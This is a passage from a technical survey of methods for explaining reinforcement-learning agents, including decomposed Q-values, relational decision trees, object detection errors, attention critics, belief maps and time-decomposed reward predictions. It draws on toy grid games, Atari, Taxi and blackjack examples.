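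Explaining a move means comparing the state it leads to with the states other moves lead to. In the second layout, the state is worth 0.81 after a move right and 0.656 after a move down. Multiplying these values by the discount gives 0.729 and 0.590, the same values as before for the two moves.

The sum is inexact when collecting one object delays collecting another. Suppose there are two crosses, one two cells to the left of the agent and one two cells to the right, and the game lasts until the agent has collected both. It can reach one on its second move and the other on its sixth, for a total of 0.9 + 0.590 = 1.49. Adding the value of each cross on its own, 0.9, gives 1.8 instead. Valuing each cross at 0.745 would correct the total, but that is too low for a cross on its own.

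Guestrin and colleagues started from a known model of the task and used linear programming, a method for optimising a quantity under linear constraints, to choose all the local functions together on a sample of environments, rather than learning each one separately by trial and error. A cross's share may therefore be a compromise between 0.9 and 0.745. This makes the total more accurate across many boards, but it isn't what the agent can expect from that cross on any particular board.

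Choosing the functions together can also bring back the problem that the same total can be split among the objects in many ways. If every board in the sample has as many crosses as circles, adding 0.2 to each cross's share and subtracting 0.2 from each circle's leaves every total unchanged. The same change would alter the total on a board with unequal numbers of crosses and circles, which is one more reason to vary the objects during training.

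### Adding up many trees

A single tree often approximates the Q-values only roughly. Golivand and colleagues use gradient boosting, which builds a series of trees and adds up their outputs. The first tree predicts the Q-values, and each later tree predicts the errors left by the trees before it. They combine this with fitted Q-learning, in which the agent collects a batch of experience, calculates the usual Q-learning target for each move, and fits the trees to all the targets at once. The trees test relations between objects, which a separate program extracts from the screen in Atari games.

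Golivand and colleagues trained their agent on two Atari games, simplified by removing some of the threats. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby. In Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. After 300,000 training steps, the agent's average score was 55 in Kangaroo and 110 in Seaquest. A standard neural agent scored 0 in both, and the highest score from two other methods that combine logic with neural training was 20.2, in Seaquest. Neural agents typically need millions of steps, so this is evidence that relational trees learn quickly, but it doesn't show that they play better once both are fully trained.

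After each round of training, the agent identified the state where its choice of action was least certain, and an expert advised it on what to do there, up to three times in Kangaroo and five in Seaquest. The expert could also specify which facts mattered, as in "when oxygen is low, move up". Without these added facts, the agent's average in Seaquest fell from 110 to 40.

The advice changes what the Q-values mean. If the advised action doesn't have the highest value, the agent raises that action's value to slightly above the best alternative. For example, if the expert advises moving up, which has a value of 0.4, and the best alternative has a value of 0.7, then with a margin of 0.05 the agent stores 0.75 for moving up and fits its trees to that number. Someone reading the trees would mistake 0.75 for the expected reward, although 0.35 of it came from the expert's advice.

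In an early test with Kangaroo, Golivand and colleagues used this kind of adjustment to favour climbing whenever the agent was on a ladder. The agent learned to climb down so that it could climb up again. Its values would faithfully explain this behaviour, because climbing down led to a state with a very high value. But that value was an artefact of the advice, and the agent received no reward for repeatedly climbing up and down.

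Golivand and colleagues describe boosted trees as interpretable but do not test whether people can follow them. They report policy fidelity, the share of rules written by GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, that the agent's policy satisfies. In Kangaroo with monkeys as a threat, advice with added facts raised policy fidelity from one rule in four to all four. Policy fidelity measures agreement with an outside opinion of good play, so an agent could satisfy every rule for reasons that no reader could extract from its trees.

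One obstacle is the length of the explanation. If the model had 20 trees and each path had three tests, a reader would have to follow 60 tests to explain one value and 120 to compare two actions. Trees that give both actions the same number don't affect the comparison, so a reader can ignore them. One could then look for the smallest set of trees that outweighs the rest, as with a minimal sufficient explanation.

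But a tree's contribution is harder to interpret than a component value. A component corresponds to a reward or an object, whereas a later tree in the series corrects the errors of earlier ones. Take the value of moving down when the cross is two cells up, which is 0.73 if the route is clear and 0.59 if the circle blocks it. Suppose the first tree tests only the position of the cross and the second tests whether the circle is in the way. In the simplest form of boosting, the numbers depend on how often the agent met each case:

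| Share of training cases with a blocked route | First tree | Second tree, blocked | Second tree, clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.66 | −0.07 | +0.07 |
| One seventh | 0.71 | −0.12 | +0.02 |

Both versions give the same totals, so the agent behaves identically. Yet the circle seems to lower the total by 0.07 in one and 0.12 in the other. In both, the second tree's two leaves differ by 0.14, which is the actual effect of blocking the route. A reader can therefore find the circle's effect by comparing leaves, but not from a single leaf's number. This is easy with two trees, but when a relation appears in many trees, alongside different conditions in each, the reader has to change that relation and recalculate the whole sum.

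One could also fit a single tree to the sum and read that instead. Its paths would be short again, but the agent would still choose its actions using the sum, so someone would have to check the tree against the sum, as with a tree fitted to a trained neural network.

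## How the choice of objects and relations limits the explanation

A tree can test only the relations its designers supplied, and a sum over objects includes only those on its list. Anything left out can still affect the game and the agent's rewards, but it cannot appear in an explanation drawn from the tree or the sum.

### Objects missing from the description

Skilled Breakout players dig a tunnel through one side of the wall of bricks so that the ball gets behind the wall and destroys many bricks before it comes back down. Puebla and Doumas's agent had no relation that involved the wall. If it happened to open a tunnel, the explanation for its moves would still be the position of the paddle relative to the ball. This would be faithful, because the agent could not aim for a tunnel. But the points from the tunnel would raise the values in the leaves, and nothing in the trees would show that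 the tunnel was the cause.

In the toy game, leaving an object out of the agent's description can distort the values it learns. Suppose that a cross is two cells above the agent, that a circle lies directly below the cross in half of all games, and that the description leaves out circles. Going straight up is worth 0.9 in games without the circle and −0.1 in games with it, so the table's entry for "up" settles at about 0.4. Going round by the left is worth 0.729 either way. The agent therefore takes the detour in every game, and the explanation based on its table is that left is worth more than up when a cross is two cells above. This explanation is faithful and even true on average, but a reader can't learn from it what is wrong with the direct route, or that the detour is unnecessary in half of the games.

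An explanation of what Garnelo and colleagues' agent does leaves out everything outside the agent's radius. The radius moves with the agent, so one step away from a circle can remove that circle from the explanation.

A detector sometimes leaves out objects that nobody decided were irrelevant. *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Sharan and colleagues, 2022) uses a detector that learns without labels to separate a foreground of game objects from a static background. Because it assumes that game objects move, a detector of this kind would probably put a ladder, a locked door or the wall in Breakout in the background, which the agent's formulas don't use.

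Other parts of an environment don't fit in a list of objects. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built Atari agents that compute relations such as distance and speed from such a list. They acknowledge that the list doesn't cover the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. An explanation could therefore give the distance to a ghost, but not whether a wall stood in between.

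### Objects that the detector gets wrong

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, present INSIGHT, an Atari agent whose object detector learns from rewards, unlike the 2016 agent's hand-set thresholds. Two pretrained vision models outline and track the objects in about 10,000 frames of a game. A smaller network learns from these frames to predict whether each object is on the screen, where it is and how large it is, and it keeps learning while the agent plays. The final policy consists of equations that turn the objects' coordinates into a score for each action.

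To measure the benefit, Luo and colleagues compared this detector with one that they froze before play began. The table gives the average error in the position of the objects that the policy uses, as a percentage of the screen's width or height:

| Game | Frozen detector | Detector that kept learning |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| BeamRider | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Enduro | 12.2% | 6.7% |
| Space Invaders | 11.1% | 8.1% |
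| Freeway | 18.7% | 14.8% |

For all objects together, the error fell only in Pong and otherwise stayed the same or rose slightly. Rewards therefore seem to improve detection mainly where it affects the agent's play. The remaining errors can still make explanations wrong. In Freeway, an error of nearly 15% of the screen could reverse "left of" and "right of" for two nearby objects.

INSIGHT also uses the language model GPT-4 to produce explanations in English. Luo and colleagues gave GPT-4 the equations, the coordinates and how sensitive the chosen action was to each coordinate. In their example from Pong, GPT-4 described the ball's movement correctly but made a mistake about the agent's paddle. They suggest this may be because the predicted coordinates fluctuated. A user would have to compare the text with the screen to notice the mistake. Luo and colleagues leave measuring the quality of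 such explanations to future work.

Many researchers avoid detection errors by taking the objects from the game's memory, as Delfosse and colleagues did for their main results. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) also gives its agents ready-made object descriptions, so its experiments do not show how detection errors would affect the explanations.

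In one test, Delfosse and colleagues added artificial errors, giving objects a 5% chance of going undetected and shifting their positions at random with a standard deviation of three pixels. Agents that chose their actions with a neural network learned about as well as without the errors in eight of nine games. But the test measured scores, and an agent can play well even when its explanation is missing objects. If the program misses each object independently 5% of the time, an explanation that depends on three objects will lack at least one in about 14% of frames.

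A program can check its labels for consistency without being given the correct ones. *SymDQN* (Amador and Gierasimczuk, 2025) uses a five-by-five grid game much like the toy game, but with added squares worth 0. Its network cuts the image into 25 cells and labels the contents of each. Training penalises the network for breaking three rules: every shape has a label, no shape has two labels, and different shapes do not share a label.

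These rules would show if a detector gave circles and crosses the same label, but not if it swapped the two labels throughout. A second network learns the reward for each label, so someone who knows the game could spot the swap, because the label "circle" would have the reward of +1 that crosses earn.

### Relations that the agent learns from play

Relations can be wrong too, even if every object is located correctly. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) point out in *GRAIL* that "left of" needs a different definition in each game. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder matters only if the ladder is on the same platform. In Skiing, the player has to steer before reaching a flag, so "left of the flag" should apply while the flag is still ahead.

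Researchers usually write such definitions by hand, but GRAIL learns them. For each relation, a small neural network takes the horizontal and vertical offsets between two objects and outputs a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Rules such as "go right if the agent is left of a ladder" then use this output.

If rewards were the only guide, the network for "left of" might learn to detect something else, such as "right of", because nothing ties its name to its behaviour. Shindo and colleagues therefore have a language model write a general definition of each relation as a short program. Training combines two goals:

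L = L_play + (1 − g · t/T) · c · L_align

L_play is the loss for poor play. L_align measures how far the learned relations differ from the language model's definitions on a 49-by-49 grid of offsets. The constant c sets the strength of the L_align term, and the constant g, between 0 and 1, sets how much that term fades during training. The current training step is t, and the total number of steps is T.

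Both goals turned out to matter in a version of Kangaroo without enemies:

| Source of the relations | Average return |
|---|---|
| Definitions written by an expert | 3,683 |
| Learned, starting from definitions by the language model Claude | 3,625 |
| Learned from rewards alone | 1,280 |
| Claude's definitions, unchanged | 910 |

Each relation depends on only two numbers, so a single heatmap can show all of it. Shindo and colleagues plotted the degree of truth for every position of the player around a ladder. Some heatmaps showed systematic mistakes in agents that still achieved reasonable returns. One network for "left of the ladder" also gave high values near a ladder on a different platform. A network for "on the ladder" gave higher values on the top platform even when the ladder was lower down, probably because reaching the top brings a large reward.

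An agent with the first fault might go right because its rule for "left of the ladder" applied, even if the player was on the wrong platform. An explanation that used this phrase would correctly identify the rule, but readers would misunderstand what the phrase meant to the agent. Shindo and colleagues report that such faults typically arise when c is too low. Raising c does not fully solve the problem, because the agents played better as their relations moved away from the language model's definitions.

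GRAIL also fixes much of the vocabulary in advance. The list of relations comes from outside, a language model writes the rules, and a program reads the objects from the game's memory. In the full games, GRAIL can mix the rules' choice of action with that of a neural network that takes the pixels as input. When it does, an explanation based on the rules accounts for only part of the decision.

### A shortcut in Pong

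A list of objects can also reveal that an agent relies on the wrong one. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents that decide in three stages a person can inspect. The first lists the objects and their properties, the second computes relations between them, and the third selects an action with a decision tree. The researchers first trained a neural network to play, then fitted the tree to it and used the tree as the agent's policy.

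In Pong, the path through one such tree compared the heights of the agent's and opponent's paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers found that the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

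In a test where the opponent was invisible but kept playing, the agents with trees dropped to the level of random play, and so did ordinary deep networks trained on the original game. The networks' drop was a surprise because saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output, had highlighted the ball as well as both paddles. The maps had seemed to show that the networks relied on sensible information.

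The deep networks' drop could also be due to never having seen a screen without an opponent. Delfosse and colleagues therefore also used a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. They conclude from both versions that the maps may not be faithful or detailed enough to reveal such a shortcut. Luo and colleagues found a similar dependence in INSIGHT, which uses equations instead of a tree. In their Pong example, the chosen action was more sensitive to the opponent's paddle than to the ball.

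Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training again. The new agents could play both the original game and the version with the invisible opponent. Leaving out an object improved the agents here, but if the designers had left the opponent out from the start, they would have had no tree that revealed the shortcut in the deep networks.

The tree was as important to this discovery as the list. When the researchers removed the relations and kept only the properties of single objects, agents with a neural network in the last stage did noticeably worse in only one of nine games, while agents with trees did worse in six. A neural network can compute distances itself, without any label that a reader could find.

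### A value that belongs to two objects together

A complete and correct list of objects is still not enough for a sum of component values if one object changes the value of another. Suppose that opening a door pays 1, but only if the agent has the key. The best-fitting sum has a constant of −0.25, a part of 0.5 for the key and a part of 0.5 for the door:

| Situation | True value of "open" | Best-fitting sum |
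|---|---|---|
| Key and door | 1 | 0.75 |
| Key only | 0 | 0.25 |
| Door only | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 |

No key part and door part can add up to the correct value in all four rows. In any such sum, the value with both objects plus the value with neither must equal the value with only the key plus the value with only the door. Here the first total is 1 and the second is 0.

The sum in the table has the smallest squared error if all four situations are equally common. It adds 0.5 for the key even when there is no door. An agent with a key but no door would therefore value "open" at 0.25 and prefer it to an action whose true value is 0.2. An explanation based on the sum would faithfully give the key as the reason, although the key is useless without a door.

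The credit also depends on what the agent has experienced. If it has never been in a situation with neither object, it can fit the other three rows exactly with 1 for the key, 1 for the door and a constant of −1. This doubles the key's part, although the rules of the game are the same. For the missing situation, the sum is −1 instead of 0.

One way to represent such a game is to add a part for the pair, as in Garnelo and colleagues' tables for pairs of object types. If this part is worth 1 when the key and door are both present, and neither object has value alone, the total matches all four rows. The explanation is then that the agent opened the door because both were present. For readers who want a separate amount for each object, Shapley values would give 0.5 to each.

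Someone has to decide which combinations of objects get their own part of the value function. Ten object types form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and even a door with two locks needs a group of three. A tree needs only two tests to cover the key and the door, but both tests must be available to it.

### Attention between objects

A neural network can instead learn which objects affect each other's value. Carvalho, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Sparse-Reward Object-Interaction Tasks in a First-person Simulated 3D Environment*, trained an agent in a simulated kitchen. Turning on the toaster there helps to make toast only if there is bread inside. The agent computes a Q-value for each combination of an interaction b and an object i, such as "turn on" and "toaster":

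Q(s, b, i) = f_b( zᵢ, Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · zⱼ, z_context )

Each z is a list of numbers that a network computes from part of the image, and z_context describes the whole scene and the agent's position. The weights wᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1 for each object i. This weighted average is called attention, and the network learns which objects should get large weights. When the agent considers the toaster, for example, a large weight on the bread brings information about the bread into the calculation. The resulting Q-value is still for one interaction with one object, but it does not show what the bread contributed, because the neural network f merges its inputs.

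Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024), in *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, use attention in a critic, a network that estimates Q-values in order to train a separate network that chooses the actions. Their agent controls a simulated robot arm that pushes coloured cubes to target positions. For their mathematical analysis, they assume that the optimal Q-value for N objects has this form:

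Q(s₁, …, s_N, a) = (1/N) · Σᵢ [ Σⱼ α(sᵢ, sⱼ, a) · v(sⱼ, a) / Σⱼ α(sᵢ, sⱼ, a) ]

Here sⱼ is the state of object j, and v(sⱼ, a) is a value that depends only on that object and the action. The positive number α(sᵢ, sⱼ, a) sets how much weight object j's value gets in the average for object i. The bracket is this weighted average of the single-object values, and the formula averages the results over all objects.

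This formula can represent the key and the door if "missing" is one of the states that an object can be in. Let a missing object have a v of 0 and an α of 99, and let a present object have an α of 1. A missing door then draws 99% of the weight away from the key. Two different choices of v give almost the same Q-values:

| Situation | v = 1 for key, 1 for door | v = 2 for key, 0 for door |
|---|---|---|
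| Key and door | 1 | 1 |
| Key only | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Door only | 0.01 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Increasing α for missing objects would bring the small entries arbitrarily close to 0. But when both objects are present, the key and the door each contribute 0.5 in the first column, while the key contributes everything in the second. Someone reading v and α would get two different explanations of practically the same behaviour.

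The formula fails if the program drops missing objects from the list. The key alone and the door alone must then each have a v of 0, so no weighted average of the two can be 1.

Haramati and colleagues prove that a critic of this form can cope with more objects than it met in training. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that, for up to M objects, the learned Q-values are accurate to within ε and the normalised attention weights to within δ. For M + k objects, where k is at most M − 1, the error in the Q-value is then at most:

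3ε + (3(M + k) + 2) · δ / (1 − γ)

For example, if a critic is trained on three objects with ε = 1, δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, its error with five objects is at most 3 + 1.7 = 4.7, while Q-values in such a task can be as high as 100. This error limit grows in proportion to the number of objects, but the theorem does not cover six or more objects in this case.

In the experiments, an agent trained on three cubes handled up to six. Its average return fell roughly linearly as the number of cubes grew, which fits the theorem, although returns measure the agent's performance and the theorem concerns errors in Q-values. In a sorting task, an agent trained on three cubes grouped 12 cubes by colour around three targets.

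The researchers also compared their method with SMORL, an earlier method that moves cubes one at a time and ignores how they affect each other. With exact positions as input, the two did about equally well when the cubes had unrelated targets, and SMORL learned faster. When the targets were next to each other, so that placing one cube could disturb another, the agent with attention succeeded in 96% of trials and SMORL in 72%.

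The trained critic is much harder to interpret than the formula. Its input is a set of "particles", small image regions with a position, a size and a description of their appearance, which another network extracts from several camera views. The particles have no labels such as "red cube" and are not matched across views. The critic passes them through several attention layers. After the first layer, the numbers for one particle contain information about others, so a large weight on the key in a later layer might reflect something about the door. A further network then computes the final Q-value without keeping a separate value for each object. Even a perfect account of the critic would not describe how the agent chose its action, because a separate actor network selects it.

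A person can still test whether two objects interact by changing the critic's input and combining four results:

Q(both) − Q(key only) − Q(door only) + Q(neither)

This measure is 0 when the value is a sum of separate parts and 1 for the true values in the key-and-door example. Other objects can stay in place during the test. With ten objects, checking every pair takes 56 evaluations: one with all the objects, ten with one removed and 45 with two removed. The results are reliable only if the critic gives accurate values for scenes with objects removed, some of which the agent may never have seen.

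## What a value leaves out about the expected future

Removing objects from a critic's input shows how much they matter to a Q-value, but not what the agent expects to happen. Suppose the discount is 0.9 and the cross's component value is 0.81. The agent may be certain to reach the cross two steps after its present action (0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81), or it may have a 90% chance of reaching it one step after that action and no chance later (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). In both cases, the component value shows that the agent expects reward from the cross, but not its route, when it will arrive or how likely it is to get there.

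### Why a Q-value does not reveal the intended outcome

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, call the future states on which an action's value is based the agent's intended outcome. They argue that one cannot in general recover this outcome from a Q-function after training, and they prove that no post-hoc interpretation of this kind is possible in any task with more than one optimal policy.

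The proof is a small example with two moves and no discount. The first move leads to an upper or a lower state and earns nothing. In the upper state, one action earns 2 and the other earns 1. In the lower state, the rewards are swapped. Both first moves are therefore worth 2, and someone who knows only that the starting state is worth 2 can't tell which branch the agent expects to take. A program trained to predict agents' futures from their Q-values would face the same problem.

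The example proves less than the theorem claims. A reader with the whole Q-table who also knows where each move leads can pick the upper branch, find the highest entry there, and trace the future after that first move. One of NeurIPS's reviewers of *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) objected that a single counterexample shows only that such explanations are not always possible. (NeurIPS is the machine learning conference that published the paper.)

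The Q-table doesn't record where moves lead. Suppose a door opens into a room containing either a cross or a star. Each prize is worth 1 and is one move away from the door. With a discount of 0.9, going through the door is worth 0.9 whichever prize is behind it, and all the other entries are the same too. Two agents trained with different rooms behind the door would therefore end up with identical tables, even though one would reach a cross and the other a star.

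The same reviewer asked why not just run the trained policy and record the states it visits. This works if the environment is available, but it shows what happens now, which may differ from what the agent learned. If someone switched the rooms after training, a simulation would show the agent reaching the star, even though the agent learned the door's value when the door led to the cross.

The argument also applies only to Q-values, and a neural network may contain more information than it outputs. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the network's internal activity to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which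 direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board.

Bush and colleagues then altered the activity to make the agent plan a longer path than it normally would. Depending on the layer they altered, the agent took the longer path in 90% to 99% of the test levels, compared with about 30% for random alterations. This is good evidence that the agent used the plan. But they had to guess what the plan consisted of, and they needed records of the agent's later moves to train the probes.

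### Recording expected states during learning

Yau and colleagues' remedy is to record the expected future while the agent learns. For every state and action, the agent keeps a belief map, which has an entry for each state-action pair it might meet later. Whenever it updates a Q-value, it also updates the matching map:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α · ( 1(s, a) + γ · H(s′, a⁺) − H(s, a) )

H(s, a) is the whole map for action a in state s. The term 1(s, a) is a map with 1 at the current state-action pair and 0 everywhere else, and a⁺ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. The paper's printed rule has a misplaced bracket, but its proof uses this version. The rule is the Q-learning update with 1(s, a) in place of the reward. Each entry in the map corresponds to one state-action pair and approaches the expected number of times the agent will take that action in that state, with later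 visits discounted.

In the second layout of the toy game, where the circle stands between the agent and the cross, the agent can move right, up twice and then left onto the cross. The map for "right" contains 1 for the first move, 0.9 and 0.81 for the two moves up, and 0.729 for the step onto the cross. The map for "up" contains 1 for the step onto the circle and 0.9 for the next step onto the cross.

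A belief map is consistent with the Q-values if multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results gives the Q-value:

Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a)[x, b] · R(x, b), summed over all states x and actions b

Here H(s, a)[x, b] is the map's entry for taking action b in state x, and R(x, b) is the reward for doing so. For "right" the sum is 0.729 × 1 = 0.729. For "up" it is 1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1.

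Yau and colleagues prove that this equality holds after every update if the Q-table and the maps both start at 0. Both sides are then equal at the start, and each update mixes old and new information in the same proportions on both sides. The mark for the current pair, multiplied by its reward, equals the reward used in the Q-value update. The map therefore shows what a Q-value is based on, even when that value is unfinished or wrong.

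The proof requires the reward to depend only on the state and action. Blackjack doesn't meet this condition, because the same decision to stop drawing cards can win or lose. The researchers therefore added separate end states for going bust, winning, tying and losing.

A blackjack experiment compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of recorded experience. Both held cards worth 7 while the dealer showed a 5. The poorly trained agent's map of expected future states overstated the chance of eventually going bust after taking a card, which explained why the agent tended to stop too early. A simulation deals cards at their true odds, so it would show the early stopping but not the false expectation behind it. The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) called for experiments showing that such mismatches occur in the real world. The blackjack result is weak evidence of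 that because the agent was deliberately given so little data.

Yau and colleagues compared the maps for two actions in Taxi, a game about collecting and delivering a passenger. In one position, moving east had a value of 7.71 and moving south 7.08. The maps showed two different routes, which the researchers describe as equally good. If so, the values probably differ because the agent had not finished learning. From the values alone, south would seem to be the worse route. In another position, the map for the second-best action showed the taxi stuck in the same state.

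For an agent with separate tables for each object, belief maps could also reveal the illusion of control. In the second layout, the cross table's map for moving down would include the circle's cell, while the circle table's map would never include it. The values 0.729 and 0 don't show this conflict.

But a map entry still mixes timing with probability. In the example at the start of this section, the entry for reaching the cross is 0.81 for both routes. The other entries differ: the certain route has an intermediate move with an entry of 0.9, while the risky route has an entry of 0.09 for whatever the agent does if it misses the cross. A reader would have to work out the odds from these numbers.

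Yau and colleagues also trained a second neural network to estimate the maps for a deep Q-network. Because neural networks start with random weights, the maps are no longer guaranteed to be consistent with the Q-values and may show expectations that the Q-values aren't based on. The researchers warn that someone might then try to correct the wrong fault.

### Predicting outcomes step by step

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, split the future by time. An outcome is a number that the designer assigns to what happens in one step, such as 1 if the agent reaches a cross and 0 otherwise. The expected future outcome h steps after the present action is:

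Oₕ(s, a) = E[ o(sₕ, aₕ, sₕ₊₁) | s₀ = s, a₀ = a, π ]

Here o is the outcome, and E is the average over everything that can happen if the agent takes action a now and then follows policy π. If the outcome is an event, Oₕ is the probability that it happens at step h. The certain cross at the start of this section has O₂ = 1, while the risky one has O₁ = 0.9.

If the outcome is a reward, adding up γʰ · Oₕ over all steps gives back the Q-value. The method can also use each reward component as a separate outcome. In the second layout, with values for the joint policy, this gives:

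| Move | Reward from | Present move | 1 step later | 2 steps later | 3 steps later | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Cross | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Up | Circle | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Right | Cross | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.729 |
| Right | Circle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table shows that a two-step delay causes the cross's −0.171 in the difference vector comparing right with up. From the number alone, the cause could equally be a smaller reward or a lower chance of getting it.

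To learn the outcomes, the method estimates their discounted sum over the next h steps, counting the present action as the first. This sum is Qₕ, and Q₀ is 0:

Qₕ(s, a) ← Qₕ(s, a) + α · ( o + γ · Qₕ₋₁(s′, a′) − Qₕ(s, a) )

The action a′ is what the policy being explained would do in s′. The outcome for a single step is the difference between neighbouring sums with the discount removed, Oₕ = (Qₕ₊₁ − Qₕ) / γʰ. For moving right, the cross has Q₃ = 0 and Q₄ = 0.729, so O₃ = 0.729 / 0.9³ = 1. Ruggeri and colleagues prove that these estimates converge under the usual conditions for Q-learning when they are stored in a table.

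The method was tested in a version of Taxi with fuel and traffic. Each attempted move uses one unit of fuel, and 10% of moves fail because of traffic. The taxi's reward is 10 for collecting the passenger, 20 for delivering them, −1 per move, and −100 for running out of fuel.

In one comparison, the taxi started from the same place with either 10 or 9 units of fuel. With 10 units, it would probably collect the passenger after 4 or 5 steps and deliver them after 9 or 10, without refuelling. With 9 units, it would probably refuel between steps 4 and 12 and reach the passenger at about step 18 or later. The predictions thus showed a threshold in the policy between 9 and 10 units. They also showed a small risk that the taxi starting with 10 units would run out of fuel at step 10. The researchers suggest that a designer could change the penalty to encourage refuelling.

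In another position, the policy preferred to move south, which led to an early delivery but also to a probability of about 0.5 that the taxi would run out of fuel at step 6. If the taxi moved east, it refueled first, but its overall risk of running out was similar, so the main advantage of going south was the shorter trip. Someone who saw only that south had the higher value would not know that the agent's preferred plan failed about half the time.

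Ruggeri and colleagues checked the predictions against exact calculations. The average squared errors were below 0.001 for all six events, and they conclude that the explanations are reliable. But some errors were much larger, especially for actions that the policy rejected. For the event "move", the largest error in the predicted probability for a rejected action averaged 0.78 over ten runs. Comparing two actions relies on the prediction for the rejected one, so a user can't assume that every explanation is accurate.

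The errors were mostly underestimates because the predictions started at 0. As with untried moves in the 2016 agent's tables, a low number may mean that an event is unlikely or that the program hasn't learned about it. Ruggeri and colleagues calculated the probability that the episode had ended by subtracting the probabilities of the other events from 1, so they labelled the result "terminated/unknown".

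These predictions also relate to the agent's Q-values differently from a belief map. Ruggeri and colleagues' method learns them from further experience after the policy is fixed, and the policy does not use them. This is how the method avoids the impossibility result. The predictions show what the policy will probably lead to, but if the agent's Q-values are wrong, they do not show which false expectations produced those values.

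Towers, Du and colleagues had already built an agent that splits expected reward by time (*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, 2024). Its network outputs the expected reward for each of the next N steps, plus one number for everything later, and the agent chooses its action by the sum. Each prediction is trained on the next state's prediction for one step sooner. Training only the sum did not recover the correct split, and the same is true for reward components.

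Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents in this way. In Breakout, the retrained agent predicted a reward about every 15 steps. A saliency map for the reward one step ahead highlighted the ball, while one for the reward 40 steps ahead gave more weight to the bricks. In Seaquest, the predicted rewards for firing were higher than those for waiting at first, then lower by a similar amount, and then equal. This implies that the agent would still get the reward if it waited, but later.

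### What the extra detail costs

On the five-by-five board with one cross and one circle, the tables would need this many entries:

| Stored information | Entries |
|---|---|
| Q-values | 55,200 |
| Component values for cross and circle | 110,400 |
| Outcomes for cross and circle over 30 steps | 3,312,000 |
| Belief maps | about 3 billion |

Each of the 55,200 state-action pairs has its own belief map, and each map needs an entry for every pair, so there are 55,200 squared entries in total. Most entries stay at 0, and storing only the others saves space, but the method is still best suited to small tasks. Yau and colleagues suggest recording human concepts, such as a pinned piece in chess, instead of complete states. An agent that works with objects already has suitable concepts, such as "next to a circle". But the map would remain consistent with the Q-values only if the recorded concepts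 determined the reward.

Belief maps need no extra games because they learn from the same moves as the Q-values, but designers have to decide to keep them before training begins. Ruggeri and colleagues' method can explain an existing policy, but they trained the predictions for 5 million steps, compared with 500,000 for the policy. Towers and colleagues' agents trained about 10% more slowly than ordinary deep Q-networks, at 248 steps per second instead of 274, and scored about as well as the agents they replaced. Their predictions describe the retrained agent, which may not have exactly the same expectations as the original.

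The prediction horizon also has to be long enough. If outcomes lie between −1 and 1, the part of the value beyond H steps can be as large as γᴴ / (1 − γ). For a 30-step horizon, this bound is 0.42 with a discount of 0.9, but 74 with a discount of 0.99, where the whole value can be at most 100. The cutoff matters less in tasks that usually end within the horizon.

A longer horizon makes the explanation harder to read. Six events over 30 steps give 180 numbers for one action and 360 for a comparison of two, whereas a list of component values would have 12 for the same comparison. Towers and colleagues' method can group neighbouring steps so that six numbers cover 30 steps, though this makes the timing less exact. A belief map is easy to read when its states are places on a board, because one can draw the expected route, but much harder when each state combines many objects' positions.

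Even the full list of numbers doesn't show which events occur together. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of collecting a cross at step 1 and a 50% chance of collecting one at step 2. It may be certain to collect exactly one cross, or it may have an even chance of collecting two or none. The prediction for each step and the expected total reward are the same in both cases. Ruggeri and colleagues propose predicting the full distribution of future outcomes, but the distribution would have to cover both steps jointly to distinguish these cases.

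## Comparison with explanations made after training a neural network

Component values and belief maps exist only if designers decide before training to record them. Most trained networks output only a value or a probability for each action. To explain such an agent, researchers can alter its input and see how the output changes, fit a simpler model to its behaviour, pick out revealing moments of its play, or examine the activity inside the network. Each of these post-hoc methods can produce a plausible but wrong explanation.

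### Blurring parts of the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made saliency maps by blurring one small round area of the screen at a time and running the network again. Covering the area with a grey square would be simpler, but the square would add edges that the game doesn't contain. Their agents compute a raw score for each action and then convert the scores into probabilities. The saliency of the point (i, j) measures how far the blur moves the scores:

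S(i, j) = ½ · Σₐ ( score of action a on the original frame − score of a on the frame blurred at (i, j) )²

A second map does the same for the network's estimate of future reward from the current state. The researchers tested one point in every five-by-five patch, so a frame of 80 by 80 pixels takes about 256 extra runs of the network.

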